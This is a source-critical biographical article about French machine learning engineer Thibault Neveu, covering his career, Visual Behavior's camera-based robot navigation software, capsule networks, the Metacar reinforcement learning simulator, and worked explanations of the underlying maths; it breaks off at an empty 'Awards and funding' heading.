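# Thibault Neveu: French machine learning engineer, YouTube teacher and co-founder of Visual Behavior

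## Thibault Neveu's training and career

Thibault Neveu is a French machine learning engineer. He teaches deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, on YouTube, and he co-founded Visual Behavior, a Lyon startup that made software for robots to navigate with cameras.

Few people have written about Neveu. The fullest account is *Thibault Neveu*, a profile in the French artificial intelligence magazine ActuIA, updated on 12 July 2025. According to it, he studied at Epitech, a computing school, then worked on a kitchen robot at Samsung Research America, and was chief technical officer of Visual Behavior from 2019.

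ActuIA is not a neutral source on Neveu. Its profile describes him as the magazine's technical expert, and the magazine worked with him on a podcast that he launched in 2024. The profile is also promotional. It calls him a "prominent figure" and an "indispensable pillar" of French technology with little evidence for either phrase, so both are best read as compliments from a colleague. Its claims about his education and employers are more credible, because a magazine that works with him probably knows these details and has little to gain by inventing them. However, only some of these claims have support elsewhere.

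### Epitech and a first job in robotics

ActuIA describes Neveu as an alumnus of Epitech but gives no years or degree. Epitech (École pour l'informatique et les nouvelles technologies, "school for computing and new technologies") is a private French school with campuses in several cities, where students learn programming largely by building projects.

The only check on this is *Thibault Neveu*, an undated biography on the programmers' question site Stack Overflow, in which Neveu wrote that he was studying computer science at Epitech in Lyon. The biography mentions neither ActuIA nor Visual Behavior, so the evidence that it describes the same man is the name, the school, the city and the interest in robotics. The match is good and confirms that he attended Epitech, but not that he graduated.

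According to the biography, Neveu also worked as a software developer at Hoomano while studying, a job ActuIA doesn't mention. He worked on robotics projects there, and said robotics was the part of computer science he cared about most. He also said he wanted to specialise in artificial intelligence and was taking machine learning courses from the University of Washington (presumably online, since he was in Lyon).

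Neveu worked in commercial robotics at Hoomano before he finished his studies and before he co-founded his own robotics company. According to Koala's *Hoomano*, an entry on a company-data site, the firm had its headquarters in Lyon and wrote software for social robots, which interact with people face to face. These included Pepper and Nao, two humanoid robots from SoftBank Robotics. Robin Jacquelin, who managed artificial intelligence projects there from 2015 to 2017 in a team of more than fifteen people, lists work on robots for train stations, shops and company reception desks, and also trained machine learning models for the robots. These sources don't show which projects Neveu worked on, and his own account gives no date that would show whether he and Jacquelin overlapped.

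### Samsung Research America and the kitchen robot

Neveu's next known employer was Samsung Research America, a research arm of the South Korean electronics company. ActuIA reports that he worked there before co-founding Visual Behavior, but does not give his dates, job title or team.

The profile is also inconsistent about what he did there. In its English text, Neveu "contributed to the development" of one of the first intelligent kitchen robots. A French paragraph at the end credits him with designing it, which would be a much larger role. ActuIA does not name the robot.

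Samsung Research America built a kitchen robot in roughly the years in question, but no source connects Neveu with it. What follows therefore describes the kind of work the laboratory did and should not be credited to him.

The machine was a robot arm for the home. Samsung (2019) showed it on 6 September 2019 at IFA, the Berlin electronics fair, where it helped the chef Michel Troisgros with a sauce. The arm salted and stirred the sauce, then grasped a utensil and held out a spoonful for the chefs to taste. Users could control it by voice or through an app and download new skills for it.

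Samsung's claim in its announcement that the arm works independently is somewhat overstated. Brian Harms, the engineer who managed the project, recalled in an interview with Samsung (2021) that his team had to plan a complex demonstration, program all of the interactions and test everything repeatedly. When Samsung showed the arm at the CES trade fair in Las Vegas a few months after Berlin, TechRadar's *Samsung CES 2020* noted that it still depended on a human co-chef. Samsung called the arm a "future product concept", meaning a prototype that was not for sale.

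Much of the effort went into the mechanics. Harms's team leader had noticed a gap between the cheap, weak arms found on crowdfunding sites and strong, expensive industrial ones. To fill it, the team designed its own servo mechanisms, the motorised joints that move to a commanded position. Harms writes on his website that the motors and gearboxes also carried the arm's load, so it did not need a heavy frame. Contact sensors covered the whole surface so that the arm stopped when it touched a person. Other parts of the job were closer to Neveu's field. Harms mentions integrating perception, the software that works out what surrounds a robot, and programming the inverse kinematics, which calculates the joint angles needed for the hand to reach a given point.

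This could be ActuIA's kitchen robot, since the employer matches and so do the years, which Harms gives as 2017 to 2020. But Neveu is not among the fifteen team members listed by Design Radiant, a design website. Such credits can omit interns and people who stayed briefly, so he may still have contributed, but his absence does count against the French wording. Harms describes himself as the first person to work on the arm, and he led it through to its public debut. If this is the robot ActuIA means, "contributed" may well be right, but "designed" is too strong. Otherwise, nobody outside the magazine has described the robot it means.

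### Visual Behavior and his present role

According to ActuIA, Neveu founded Visual Behavior in Lyon with Rémi Agier in 2019 and held the top technical post. The French hosting company OVHcloud names Agier as chief executive on *Visual Behavior*, a page where it promotes startups.

Neveu's page on GitHub, a site where programmers publish and share code, links him to the company independently of the magazine. He has pinned two of Visual Behavior's code collections to the top of the page. GitHub allows users to pin only what they own or have contributed to, so this is decent evidence that he wrote some of the company's code. It doesn't establish his rank, and he describes himself there as a "Software and Artificial Intelligence Engineer", with no mention of founding or running anything. ActuIA is therefore the only source for the founding date and his title of chief technical officer, and no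 LinkedIn profile, Epitech page or conference biography has surfaced to check them against.

ActuIA links three of its own articles to Neveu, all from March to May 2022. Two announce new issues of the magazine, and the third announces a programming contest that Visual Behavior was about to hold in Lyon. ActuIA was therefore publicising the company at least three years before the current version of the profile. This makes it more likely that the magazine knew who ran the company, but less likely that it would have written anything unflattering.

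It is also carelessly written in places. The English text describes Visual Behavior as changing the "autonomy sector", while the French refers to the car industry. Other descriptions of the company fit the English better. OVHcloud writes of mobile robots, and *Visual Behavior*, a listing by the French business network Minalogic, gives vehicles as one use alongside mobile and industrial robots.

In July 2025, ActuIA's profile of Neveu listed him as chief technical officer of Visual Behavior. This is the newest dated statement about his job, but the information may predate July 2025. The latest event in the profile is the 2024 podcast launch, and the passage on "recent developments" is about 2023. Whoever updated the page may not have checked whether he still held the post. As of late 2026, no later source confirms that he does.

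His GitHub page is undated, so it does not settle the matter. It does describe work he chose to do outside the company. Neveu writes there that he is working on reinforcement learning, with the strategy game StarCraft as the testing ground. Reinforcement learning is one of two ways of training a neural network that come up throughout his projects.

### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a program that turns one set of numbers into another through many small, adjustable steps, each performed by a unit. The unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, adds one more adjustable number (the bias), and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Without the simple function, any stack of layers would be equivalent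 to a single round of multiplying and adding, so extra layers would have no benefit.

At first the weights are random and so the output is useless. Training changes the weights. It needs a measure of how wrong the output is, the loss, and a rule for reducing it:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $w$ is a weight, $L$ is the loss, and the fraction is the slope, which is how fast the loss rises as the weight rises. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The minus sign moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss.

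The simplest case is a network with a single weight of 0.5 that multiplies its input by that weight. For a training example with input 2 and correct answer 3, the network outputs 1, which is 2 too low. If the loss is the square of the error, the loss is 4. The slope of the loss is −8, so raising the weight will lower the loss. With a learning rate of 0.05, the new weight is 0.5 + 0.05 × 8 = 0.9, the network outputs 1.8, and the loss falls to 1.44. Further rounds bring the weight closer to 1.5, which gives the correct answer. A real network does the same with millions of weights or more, using backpropagation to find all the slopes in one pass from the last layer to the first.

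In that example somebody already knew the answer was 3. Learning from examples labelled with the correct answer is called supervised learning. To train a network that recognises traffic signs, a programmer collects photographs of signs, labels each with the correct name, and uses the rule above to move the network's guesses towards those names. The quality of the collection limits what the network can learn. Geoffrey Daniel spends a whole session on building the data set in *Réseaux de neurones et deep learning*, an introductory course at the French research body CEA.

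Nobody can label every move in a game of StarCraft, because nobody knows the best move in every position. Reinforcement learning does without the answers. The program acts, something happens, and it receives a reward, a number that is high when things went well. One of the simplest training rules of this kind is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \eta \, R \, \frac{\partial \log \pi(a \mid s)}{\partial \theta}$$

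where $\theta$ is a weight, $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the network gives to action $a$ in situation $s$, and $R$ is the reward that followed. A positive reward makes the action more likely next time, and a larger reward pushes harder. A negative one makes it less likely.

The drawback is that a reward carries much less information than a label, which gives the network the right answer. A reward only grades what the program tried, so the program has to try many things, including bad ones. Rewards can also come late. A player may win a match after thousands of actions, and the single number at the end does not show which decisions helped and which nearly lost the match.

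Both kinds of training work on images, the area where deep learning first did well. Éduscol, the French education ministry's site for teachers, attributes the success of neural networks, a technology some sixty years old, to growth in computing power and the arrival of huge quantities of data. The early advances it lists are all in computer vision, software that extracts information from images: recognising objects, locating defects on production lines and detecting disease in medical scans.

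To a computer, a colour image of 640 by 480 points is a grid of 921,600 numbers, three for each point. The numbers record colour and brightness, but not how far away anything is or whether it is a floor or a person. Before a robot can use its cameras to cross a room, software has to turn these numbers into facts the robot can act on. According to OVHcloud, Visual Behavior set out to provide three such facts: which areas the robot can drive through, where the obstacles are, and where the robot itself is. The robot can use the first two to avoid a collision in the next second or so, but it also needs its own position to follow a planned route.

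## Projects, videos and a podcast for people learning AI

Neveu's earliest project with a known date is a program that recognises traffic signs. He created its GitHub page, *Capsnet*, on 6 November 2017 under the username thibo73800. He trained the program with ordinary supervised learning but used a more unusual network, a capsule network, which three Google researchers had published the month before. He wrote it in TensorFlow, Google's free machine learning library.

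### A traffic-sign classifier built from capsules

A convolutional network was the usual choice for such a task in 2017. It applies the same small set of weights to every patch of an image, so once it has learned to detect a feature in one place, such as a curved edge, it can detect that feature anywhere in the image. Each unit outputs a single number for how strongly its feature is present. Many of these networks then use max-pooling, which keeps only the largest number in each neighbourhood and loses the feature's exact position.

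*Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) proposes a way to keep that information. Each capsule is a group of units that together output a vector, a list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow. The arrow's length represents the probability that an object is present, and its direction represents the object's properties, including its pose (position, size and orientation). If a sign tilts, the arrow should turn but stay the same length.

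A probability can't exceed 1, but a sum of weighted inputs can. The squashing function fixes this:

$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{s} \rVert^2}{1+\lVert \mathbf{s} \rVert^2}\;\frac{\mathbf{s}}{\lVert \mathbf{s} \rVert}$$

Here $\mathbf{s}$ is the capsule's total input and $\mathbf{v}$ is its output. The second fraction is a vector of length 1 in the input's direction, and the first sets the output's length. An input of length $L$ gives an output of length $L^2/(1+L^2)$, so a length of 3 becomes 0.9 and a length of 0.1 becomes about 0.01. In training, the capsule for the correct answer adds to the loss while its output is shorter than 0.9, and each of the others adds to it while its output is longer than 0.1. To add nothing to the loss, the correct capsule therefore needs an input of length 3 or more, and the others need inputs of length 1/3 or less.

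Capsules in one layer pass their vectors to the next by a procedure called routing by agreement. Suppose one capsule has detected a red rim and another the digits "50", and the next layer has one capsule for speed-limit signs and one for stop signs. Each lower capsule multiplies its vector by learned weights to make a prediction for each sign. To use made-up numbers, both predictions for the speed-limit sign might be (2, 0), while those for the stop sign might be (0, 2) and (0, −2), which contradict each other.

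At first each lower capsule splits its output equally between the two signs. The speed-limit capsule receives half of each prediction, for a total of (2, 0), and squashing gives it a length of 0.8. The stop-sign capsule receives two halves that cancel. The network then scores each prediction by its scalar product with the resulting output, which is large when the two arrows are long and point the same way. The scores are 1.6 for the speed limit and 0 for the stop sign. Converted into shares that add up to 1, they give the speed limit 83% of each lower capsule's output. On the next pass its capsule reaches a length of 0.92. The network repeats this process for every new image, but the learned weights stay fixed after training.

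Using three passes, Sabour and colleagues' network misread 0.25% of the test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, against 0.39% for a convolutional network with more than four times as many parameters. It also read 79% of distorted digits correctly, against 66%, although it had not been trained on them. The results gave less support to routing itself. Without an additional training task, in which the network had to redraw its input, three passes did no better than a single pass, which leaves the shares equal.

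Neveu had to adapt the design because the road sign images are colour photographs and the signs come in many more types than digits. Parouty's *German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB)*, a course page about the collection he used, lists 39,209 training images and 12,630 test images in 43 classes. Neveu reported 99% accuracy on his training images, 98% on validation images (used to check progress) and 97% on test images. If he used the whole test set, the network misread about 380 signs.

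That is a respectable score, but an ordinary convolutional network could match it. The project page *Traffic Sign Classification Using CNNs* (2018) reports 97.2% for one on the same German signs. Neveu rounded his figures and described his code as a work in progress, with a badge marking it 80% complete, so the two results can't settle which design is better, but capsules gave him no obvious advantage.

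### What became of capsule networks

Mukhometzianov and Carrillo (2018) ran a more direct comparison in *CapsNet comparative performance evaluation for image classification*. They trained capsule networks on four image datasets and, for each dataset, also trained an established method suited to it.

| Images | Established method | Its accuracy | Its training time | Capsule network's accuracy | Capsule network's training time |
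|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale faces | Fisherfaces, a statistical method | 98.2% | about 5 minutes | 95.3% | about 24 hours |
| MIT faces | Fisherfaces | 98.3% | about 1 minute | 99.87% | about 14 hours |
| Belgian traffic signs | small convolutional network | 98.2% | under 1 minute | 92% | 16 hours |
| CIFAR-100, everyday objects | 50-layer convolutional network | 65.5% | 20 hours | 18% | 18 hours |

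The capsule network did better only on the MIT faces. The CIFAR-100 result makes it look worse than it should, because the convolutional network had already trained on another large collection and then went through the new images 200 times, while the capsule network went through them only 35 times before time ran out. On traffic signs the accuracy gap was much smaller, and the difference in time, a minute versus 16 hours, is more telling. The two networks ran on different machines, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference. Mukhometzianov and Carrillo still thought the design was promising and expected larger versions to do better.

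Later work mostly went against that hope. Paik, Kwak and Kim (2019), in *Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm*, tested five routing methods and found that they often did worse than assigning the shares equally or even at random. In most cases routing left the network's answer unchanged and only made the shares more extreme.

Peer, Stabinger and Rodríguez-Sánchez (2019), in *Limitation of Capsule Networks*, proved that two leading routing methods, including routing by agreement, prevent a capsule network from distinguishing an input from its negative. In routing by agreement, reversing every vector that enters a capsule layer also reverses every prediction and every output. The scores multiply a prediction by an output, so the two minus signs cancel and the shares stay the same. The outputs keep their old lengths, which decide the answer, so the answer doesn't change either.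 Peer and colleagues proposed a change to the routing that removes this flaw.

*Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues, 2023) reported the most damaging results. Capsule networks were supposed to break a scene into objects and objects into parts, with routing linking each part to the right whole. The paper found no sign of this across 121 network designs. In one design, with 16 capsules in each layer but the last, the middle layers sent their output along nearly the same paths whatever the image. Many capsules also stopped working during training because the gradients used to adjust their weights shrank towards zero. By the fourth layer, only about six of the 16 were still active.

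Mitterreiter and colleagues concluded that capsule networks probably can't scale beyond toy problems. The best capsule design they knew of correctly classified 60% of the images in ImageNet, a large and varied collection, while the best conventional networks reached about 90%. Capsules are still used for narrower tasks. *Capsule Network-Based Multimodal Fusion for Mortgage Risk Assessment from Unstructured Data Sources* (2025) applies them to lending and cites strong results in medical imaging and text classification.

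In November 2017, Neveu backed a design that did not last in mainstream computer vision, though he couldn't have known that at the time. His code was more useful as an early example for other programmers to study. By early 2024, *Capsnet* had 177 stars (likes or bookmarks from GitHub users) and 90 forks (copies that others can modify). Neveu had last changed it in March 2018.

### Metacar, a driving simulator in the browser

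Three months after that change, Neveu moved from recognising road signs to driving. In *Metacar*, a post to a TensorFlow.js discussion group on 17 June 2018, Neveu (2018) announced a simulator in which programs learn to drive by reinforcement learning. TensorFlow.js is the version of TensorFlow that runs in a web browser. Metacar also runs in the browser, so learners could try it by opening a web page. Neveu asked for feedback and collaborators, and the few replies were enthusiastic.

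The simulator shows a small car from above, on a road it may share with other vehicles. Metacar is meant to make reinforcement learning accessible to everyone "through solving fun problems", according to its README. Users can choose a ready-made level or draw their own, and they can stop the traffic or move the cars to random positions.

At each step the program can read the state, a set of numbers describing the car's situation, mainly its speed and the readings of a simulated lidar. A real lidar measures distance with laser light, but Metacar's simpler version uses a grid of points near the car to detect vehicles, road and other ground. A three-by-three grid would give nine readings, or ten numbers with the speed. The state can also include acceleration and steering angle.

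The program then chooses one of five actions, numbered 0 to 4: forward, left, right, back or wait. The simulator moves the car and returns a reward. A car driving forward gets a positive reward as long as it stays on the road and a negative one when it leaves. For more realistic controls, users can switch to a second mode, in which the program sets the throttle and steering angle as continuous values.

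The README includes what Neveu describes as a simple training loop. It runs 100 times, and each time it reads the state, sends action 0 and receives a reward. The loop doesn't use the state or the reward, and it has no weights or stored values to update. The car therefore drives forward at every step, even if it has left the road at a bend. The loop shows beginners how to communicate with the simulator, but they still have to write the learning code themselves.

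Q-learning is one way to write it. The program keeps a value, $Q(s,a)$, for each action $a$ in each state $s$. The value estimates the total reward that will follow, with later rewards counting for less. After each step the program updates it:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the new state, and the term with "max" is the value of the best action in that state. The discount $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate.

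As an illustration, which doesn't come from Neveu's code, let the value of driving forward be 0.5. The car drives forward, stays on the road and earns a reward of 1. The best action in its new position has a value of 0.6. With a discount of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1, the new value is

$$0.5 + 0.1\,(1 + 0.9 \times 0.6 - 0.5) = 0.604$$

The reward and the discounted next value add up to 1.54, and the update moves the old value a tenth of the way there. If the car had left the road instead, with a reward of −1 and a best next value of 0, the value would have fallen to 0.35. Over many drives, these updates give driving forward a high value on a straight road and a low one before a bend. The program also needs to try a random action now and then, or it may never learn that turning works better.

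A table of values soon becomes too large. If each of nine lidar points could register a vehicle, road or other ground, there would be 19,683 possible patterns. With five actions, the table would need 98,415 values, before counting the car's speed. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network that estimates the values. But deep Q-learning doesn't work directly with continuous steering, because the program can't compare infinitely many angles to find the best one.

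At least some of Neveu's code dealt with this problem. In his announcement, he mentions several demos, including one that trained a policy (the rule that picks an action for each state) with TensorFlow.js, but he doesn't name an algorithm. Another programmer, wassname, credits Metacar for the DDPG code in *rl 2d walker*, a project that teaches a simulated ragdoll to walk.

OpenAI's teaching page *Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* describes the method, DDPG, as deep Q-learning for continuous actions. DDPG trains one network to estimate the value of an action in a given state and another to output an action for that state. To improve the second network, the program calculates how the estimated value would change if the action changed slightly, then adjusts the network's weights so that the next action scores higher. This way, the program doesn't have to search through every angle.

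This fits Metacar's continuous mode, though the demo Neveu announced in June 2018 may not have been the one with DDPG. No source names the algorithms in the other demos. Neveu also published the demo website as a package, *Metacar: Demo*, for learners to use as an example. It would have helped anyone stuck at the README's empty training loop. The last saved copy of the package page shows no weekly downloads.

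### The YouTube channel

Neveu has also taught artificial intelligence through a YouTube channel. He writes that *aihub*, another of his GitHub repositories, holds the channel's code for machine learning, deep learning and reinforcement learning. Viewers can run the code themselves, and other users have forked the repository 61 times.

The only figure for the channel's audience comes from ActuIA, which reports over a million views. Readers could check this against YouTube's public view counts, so the magazine would have had little reason to exaggerate. The number of viewers could be much smaller, since fifty videos with 20,000 views each would reach a million, and many of those views could come from the same students returning for the next lesson.

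Neither source gives the channel's start date, language or series names. Its level is also uncertain, although the code suggests viewers who can program a little or want to learn. Neveu's GitHub profile also includes a set of notebooks "to help you started with tensorflow 2.0". Such notebooks suit teaching because they combine explanations with code that the reader can run piece by piece. In the first version of TensorFlow, which Neveu had used for his traffic signs, programmers normally had to describe a whole calculation before running any of it. Version 2.0 runs each line immediately by default, which makes mistakes easier to find. People who had learned the old version needed new examples too. It is unclear whether Neveu made the notebooks to accompany videos.

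### A podcast and a debate on ethics

In 2024 Neveu and ActuIA launched *Dialogue Machine*, a podcast on YouTube and audio platforms in which he interviews other specialists. ActuIA describes it as a series of discussions about the range of views in French artificial intelligence, and names one guest, Gaël Varoquaux. Varoquaux is a researcher who helped create scikit-learn, a widely used free machine learning library that Neveu had used in his traffic-sign classifier.

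Varoquaux was a good choice for a podcast aimed at people who want to understand the field. The podcast's range is hard to judge, because ActuIA doesn't name the other "renowned experts" it mentions or give the number of episodes. ActuIA's profile presented the podcast as active in July 2025, but no later source shows whether it has continued.

The year before, Neveu had already moderated a round table on ethics in industry at the 2023 SophI.A Summit, an artificial intelligence conference in Sophia Antipolis, a technology park near Nice. The magazine ActuIA reads too much into this when it treats it as a sign of his commitment to responsible technology. A moderator's job is to draw out other people's opinions, and the magazine quotes nothing that Neveu said there.

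No published text includes a statement by Neveu on how fast artificial intelligence will advance or what risks it carries, though he may well have given his opinions in the podcast or his videos. His written views are about his own interests and teaching. For example, he hoped in Metacar's README that enjoyable problems would bring more people to reinforcement learning.

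## Visual Behavior and its camera software for robots

In Metacar, the simulator gives the driving program a description of the car's surroundings, but a real robot has to work out its surroundings itself. Visual Behavior, which Neveu co-founded in 2019, wanted mobile robots to do this using only cameras.

Visual Behavior's case for its software was mostly about cost. According to the company's entry in the Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche's *Palmarès 2022* (2022), the official list of winners of a French innovation contest, designers of vision systems have to trade the cost of sensors and development against the system's intelligence. The company proposed to avoid this trade-off by using software to do the work of expensive sensors, such as radars and 3D lidars. Minalogic gives the software's early name as the "Artificial Visual Cortex", after the part of the brain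 that processes what the eyes see.

Agier, the chief executive, argued from the example of children, who walk before they talk. On OVHcloud's page he says the company concentrates on a robot's intelligence "rather than on the number and nature of sensors". Children can cross a room using two eyes and a brain, with some help from balance and touch. This shows that the goal is possible in principle, but not that the software of the early 2020s could reach it.

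### What cameras save and what they make harder

Cameras are cheap, small and easy to replace. They also record colour and texture, which help software distinguish a person from a pillar, whereas a lidar mostly returns distances.

Les Echos (2025) lists four kinds of camera: the ordinary cameras found in phones, fisheye cameras with a 120-degree view, cameras that see all the way round, and event cameras. Davide Scaramuzza, who heads a robotics group at the University of Zurich, explains in the article that each pixel of an event camera works independently and sends a signal only when the brightness changes. There is little data to process, so the delay is only about 0.2 milliseconds. An ordinary camera taking 30 images a second delivers one every 33 milliseconds, in which time a robot moving at 2 metres a second travels almost 7 centimetres. Visual Behavior chose standard cameras and had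 to accept this delay.

Distance is a bigger problem. A lidar can measure it by timing a pulse of light to an object and back. A camera records the direction light came from but not how far it travelled, so a toy car nearby and a real car far away can fill the same pixels. With one camera, software has to estimate distance from clues such as the usual size of a car, and the estimate may be wrong when an object is unfamiliar.

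Two cameras side by side make the problem easier. A nearby object appears in a different position in each image, and this shift, the disparity, gives the distance:

$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}$$

Here $Z$ is the distance, $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $B$ is the gap between the cameras and $d$ is the disparity in pixels. Suppose the focal length is 500 pixels and the cameras are 8 centimetres apart. An object 1 metre away then has a disparity of 40 pixels, and one 8 metres away has a disparity of 5. If the software measures each disparity one pixel too small, it places the near object only about 3 centimetres too far away, but the far one 2 metres too far away.

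The software also has to find the same point in both images. This is hard on a blank white wall, where every patch looks like its neighbours, and in a dark room there may be nothing to match. A lidar works in the dark because it emits its own light. Removing the lidar therefore saves money on hardware, but the software then has to make difficult distance estimates many times a second.

### The published packages

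Visual Behavior used the name Aloception for both its commercial vision product and a set of programming packages that it published on GitHub. The packages are tools for people who train vision networks, and installing them would not be enough to make a robot navigate a warehouse.

Visual Behavior's README describes three packages: Aloscene, which handles data; Alodataset, which loads collections of images; and Alonet, which contains the neural networks. They run on the free deep learning library PyTorch and on PyTorch Lightning, which automates much of the routine work of training.

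The contents page of *Aloception's documentation* lists several kinds of Aloscene data besides images: two- and three-dimensional boxes around objects, masks that mark which pixels belong to an object, disparity, and camera calibration, which describes a camera's lens and position. Most of these would help a company trying to recover a three-dimensional scene from flat images.

Alodataset puts well-known public collections into the same format. They include COCO (everyday photographs), CrowdHuman (crowds), MOT17 (videos of pedestrians) and Waymo's recordings from self-driving cars. Others, such as FlyingChairs2 and Sintel, contain computer-generated scenes. The software that renders these scenes can record how far every pixel moved between two frames, which nobody can label by hand in real video. According to Visual Behavior's *Alodataset*, programmers can try a small sample of most of the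 collections before downloading anything large.

In its entry in the ministry's list, the company promised "bio-inspired" self-learning that would need less data and make little use of outside databases. The public code does not support the claim about data, since the published packages load outside databases and their tutorials train networks on labelled examples in the usual way. The commercial software may have worked differently.

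The code was also restricted to non-commercial use. An early copy of the README lists its licence as Creative Commons Attribution-NonCommercial-ShareAlike 4.0, which required users to credit the company and publish any adapted version under the same terms. A robot manufacturer needed separate permission to put the code in a product. The company may have changed the terms since, so it is worth checking the licence file in the current repository before using the packages.

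### Three models from other laboratories

The README lists three models in Alonet. Other researchers invented all three, and Visual Behavior linked each one to its inventors' paper.

DETR, which Nicolas Carion and colleagues at Facebook published in 2020, finds objects in an image and draws a box around each. Earlier detectors typically produced many overlapping boxes, then deleted the duplicates with a hand-written rule. DETR makes a fixed number of guesses, 100 in the original version, and each guess is either a labelled box or "no object". It uses a transformer, a type of network in which every element can use information from every other, so each guess can depend on the others.

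The network learns to avoid duplicates through the way training pairs its guesses with the real objects. Suppose a photograph shows a person and a bag, and the network makes three guesses. A cost measures how badly each guess fits each object (the numbers here are made up):

| Guess | Cost as the person | Cost as the bag |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 7 |
| C | 9 | 3 |

The pairing with the lowest total, 4, assigns the person to guess A and the bag to guess C. Guess B was nearly right about the person, but training still pushes it towards "no object". After many such corrections, the network stops detecting the same person twice.

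Deformable DETR, by Xizhou Zhu and colleagues (also 2020), reduces the number of these comparisons. DETR divides an image into a coarse grid and compares every cell with every other. In a 640 by 480 pixel image, cells 32 pixels wide give 300 cells and 90,000 comparisons. Small objects need a finer grid, but cells 8 pixels wide would give 4,800 cells and 23 million comparisons. Deformable DETR instead samples a few points for each cell, and the network learns where to place them. With four points per cell, the fine grid needs only 19,200 samples. Zhu and colleagues reported better detection of small objects than DETR with about a tenth of the training.

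Zachary Teed and Jia Deng of Princeton University designed RAFT, also in 2020, to calculate optical flow, which is how far and in which direction each pixel has moved between two frames. It measures how similar each small patch of the first frame is to each patch of the second, starts with an estimate of zero motion, and improves that estimate step by step. A robot can use optical flow to detect a person walking across its path. Optical flow also gives some information about distance, because when the robot moves sideways, near objects shift across the image faster than far ones.

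None of the three models produces a map of the floor, which was the central feature of the commercial product, and Visual Behavior seems to have kept that part private.

### Augmented tensors

The company mainly added supporting software around these models. Visual Behavior's *About augmented tensors* describes the central piece. Deep learning programs store nearly everything in tensors, which are arrays of numbers. If an ordinary tensor holds the numbers 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3, the programmer has to remember whether they are the centre, width and height of a box or the positions of two corners, and whether they are fractions of the image or in some other unit. An augmented tensor stores this information along with the numbers, and it can also carry labels, such as the boxes that belong to an image.

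The benefit is easiest to see when a programmer crops an image. Take one that is 640 pixels wide and 480 high, with a box around a person. The box has its centre at (0.5, 0.5), the middle of the image, and a relative width of 0.3. Its width in pixels is

$$0.3 \times 640 = 192$$

so it runs from column 224 to column 416. Now the programmer keeps only the middle 320 columns, from 160 to 480. The person is still 192 pixels wide, but the image has shrunk, and the relative width becomes

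$$\frac{192}{320} = 0.6$$

If the label stayed at 0.3, the box would be 96 pixels wide and cover only half of the person.

Mistakes are harder to notice with an off-centre crop. If the programmer keeps the left half of the image, columns 0 to 320, the crop cuts through the person and leaves 96 pixels of the box's width. The relative width is 96/320, or 0.3, the same as before the crop. But the centre of the box has moved from 0.5 to 0.85, so a programmer who checked only the width would miss the mistake.

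Programmers often crop, flip and resize training images to give a network more variety to learn from. If a label no longer matches its altered image, the program keeps training on the wrong answer without crashing, and the only symptom may be a network that performs a little worse than it should.

With an augmented tensor, one command changes an image and its labels together. Visual Behavior's reference page for programmers, *Augmented Tensor*, describes a crop command that takes a start and an end as fractions of the image, so (0.25, 0.75) selects the middle 320 columns of the example. The page also lists commands to flip, resize, pad and shift an image. The commands also work on labels attached to other labels. One of the company's sample photographs has 19 boxes, each with its own label for the type of object, including five people, two handbags and six oranges. The tutorial selects the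 boxes for people and handbags as two separate sets, then mirrors the photograph, and both sets move with it.

Augmented tensors also save conversions by hand. In another example from the tutorial, two boxes start out as fractions of an image. The programmer converts them to pixels in an image 500 pixels square and asks how much they overlap. The first box has an area of 22,500 pixels, the second 30,000, and they share 12,500. The usual measure divides the shared area by the total area that the boxes cover:

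$$\frac{12{,}500}{22{,}500 + 30{,}000 - 12{,}500} = 0.3125$$

Researchers use this measure to score detectors. The result is meaningless if one box is in pixels and the other in fractions. Augmented tensors are meant to prevent this kind of mistake.

The package can't prevent every error. Programmers have to use its commands, since ordinary arithmetic can change the numbers without updating what they refer to. For example, multiplying the first box by 0.5 moves its corners from 175 and 325 to 87.5 and 162.5, but the tensor still describes a box in a 500-pixel image, so the box is in the wrong place. The company advised converting to an ordinary tensor before such operations. Visual Behavior's *Aloscene* adds that the whole design relied on an experimental feature of PyTorch and calls for caution in using it.

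### The bird's-eye view and the development kit

The commercial version of Aloception turned camera images into a bird's-eye map of the robot's surroundings. In September 2023, Visual Behavior launched a development kit for makers of robots and other mobile machines to try it (Visual Behavior, 2023). According to the press release, the map combined drivable areas, fixed and moving obstacles, people, and depth. The kit came with a camera from Luxonis, an American manufacturer, and the company promised that customers could plug it in and start testing.

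A map from above suits a robot because a route planner works in metres across the floor, while a camera image is in pixels. For a point on a flat floor, the conversion is simple. If a camera faces straight ahead from a height $h$, a floor point that appears $y$ pixels below the horizon is at a distance of

$$Z = \frac{fh}{y}$$

If a camera has a focal length of 500 pixels and is half a metre above the floor, a point on the floor that appears 100 pixels below the horizon is 2.5 metres away, and one 50 pixels below is 5 metres away.

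But the formula works only for the floor. The edge of a coffee table, 40 centimetres high and 1 metre ahead, also appears 50 pixels below the horizon. Software that mistook it for floor would place it 5 metres away, and the robot would drive into the table. To produce a useful bird's-eye view, the software must therefore recognise obstacles or measure their depth, and treat the hidden space behind them as unknown. The press release does not explain how Aloception did this. It also does not name the Luxonis model, so it is unclear whether the kit measured depth with two lenses or estimated it from one. CES's *Aloception*, an awards page from the Las Vegas trade fair, adds only that the software could run with one or more cameras, with different lenses and in different positions.

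The company called the kit the first all-in-one system of its type, but the press release includes no price, customers or performance figures. A robot maker would have wanted to know how large the distance errors were at 1 metre and at 5, how often the software missed a glass door or a thin table leg, and how many maps it produced each second. Without such figures, readers cannot tell from the published material whether cameras and software replaced a lidar, as the company intended.

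### Awards and funding

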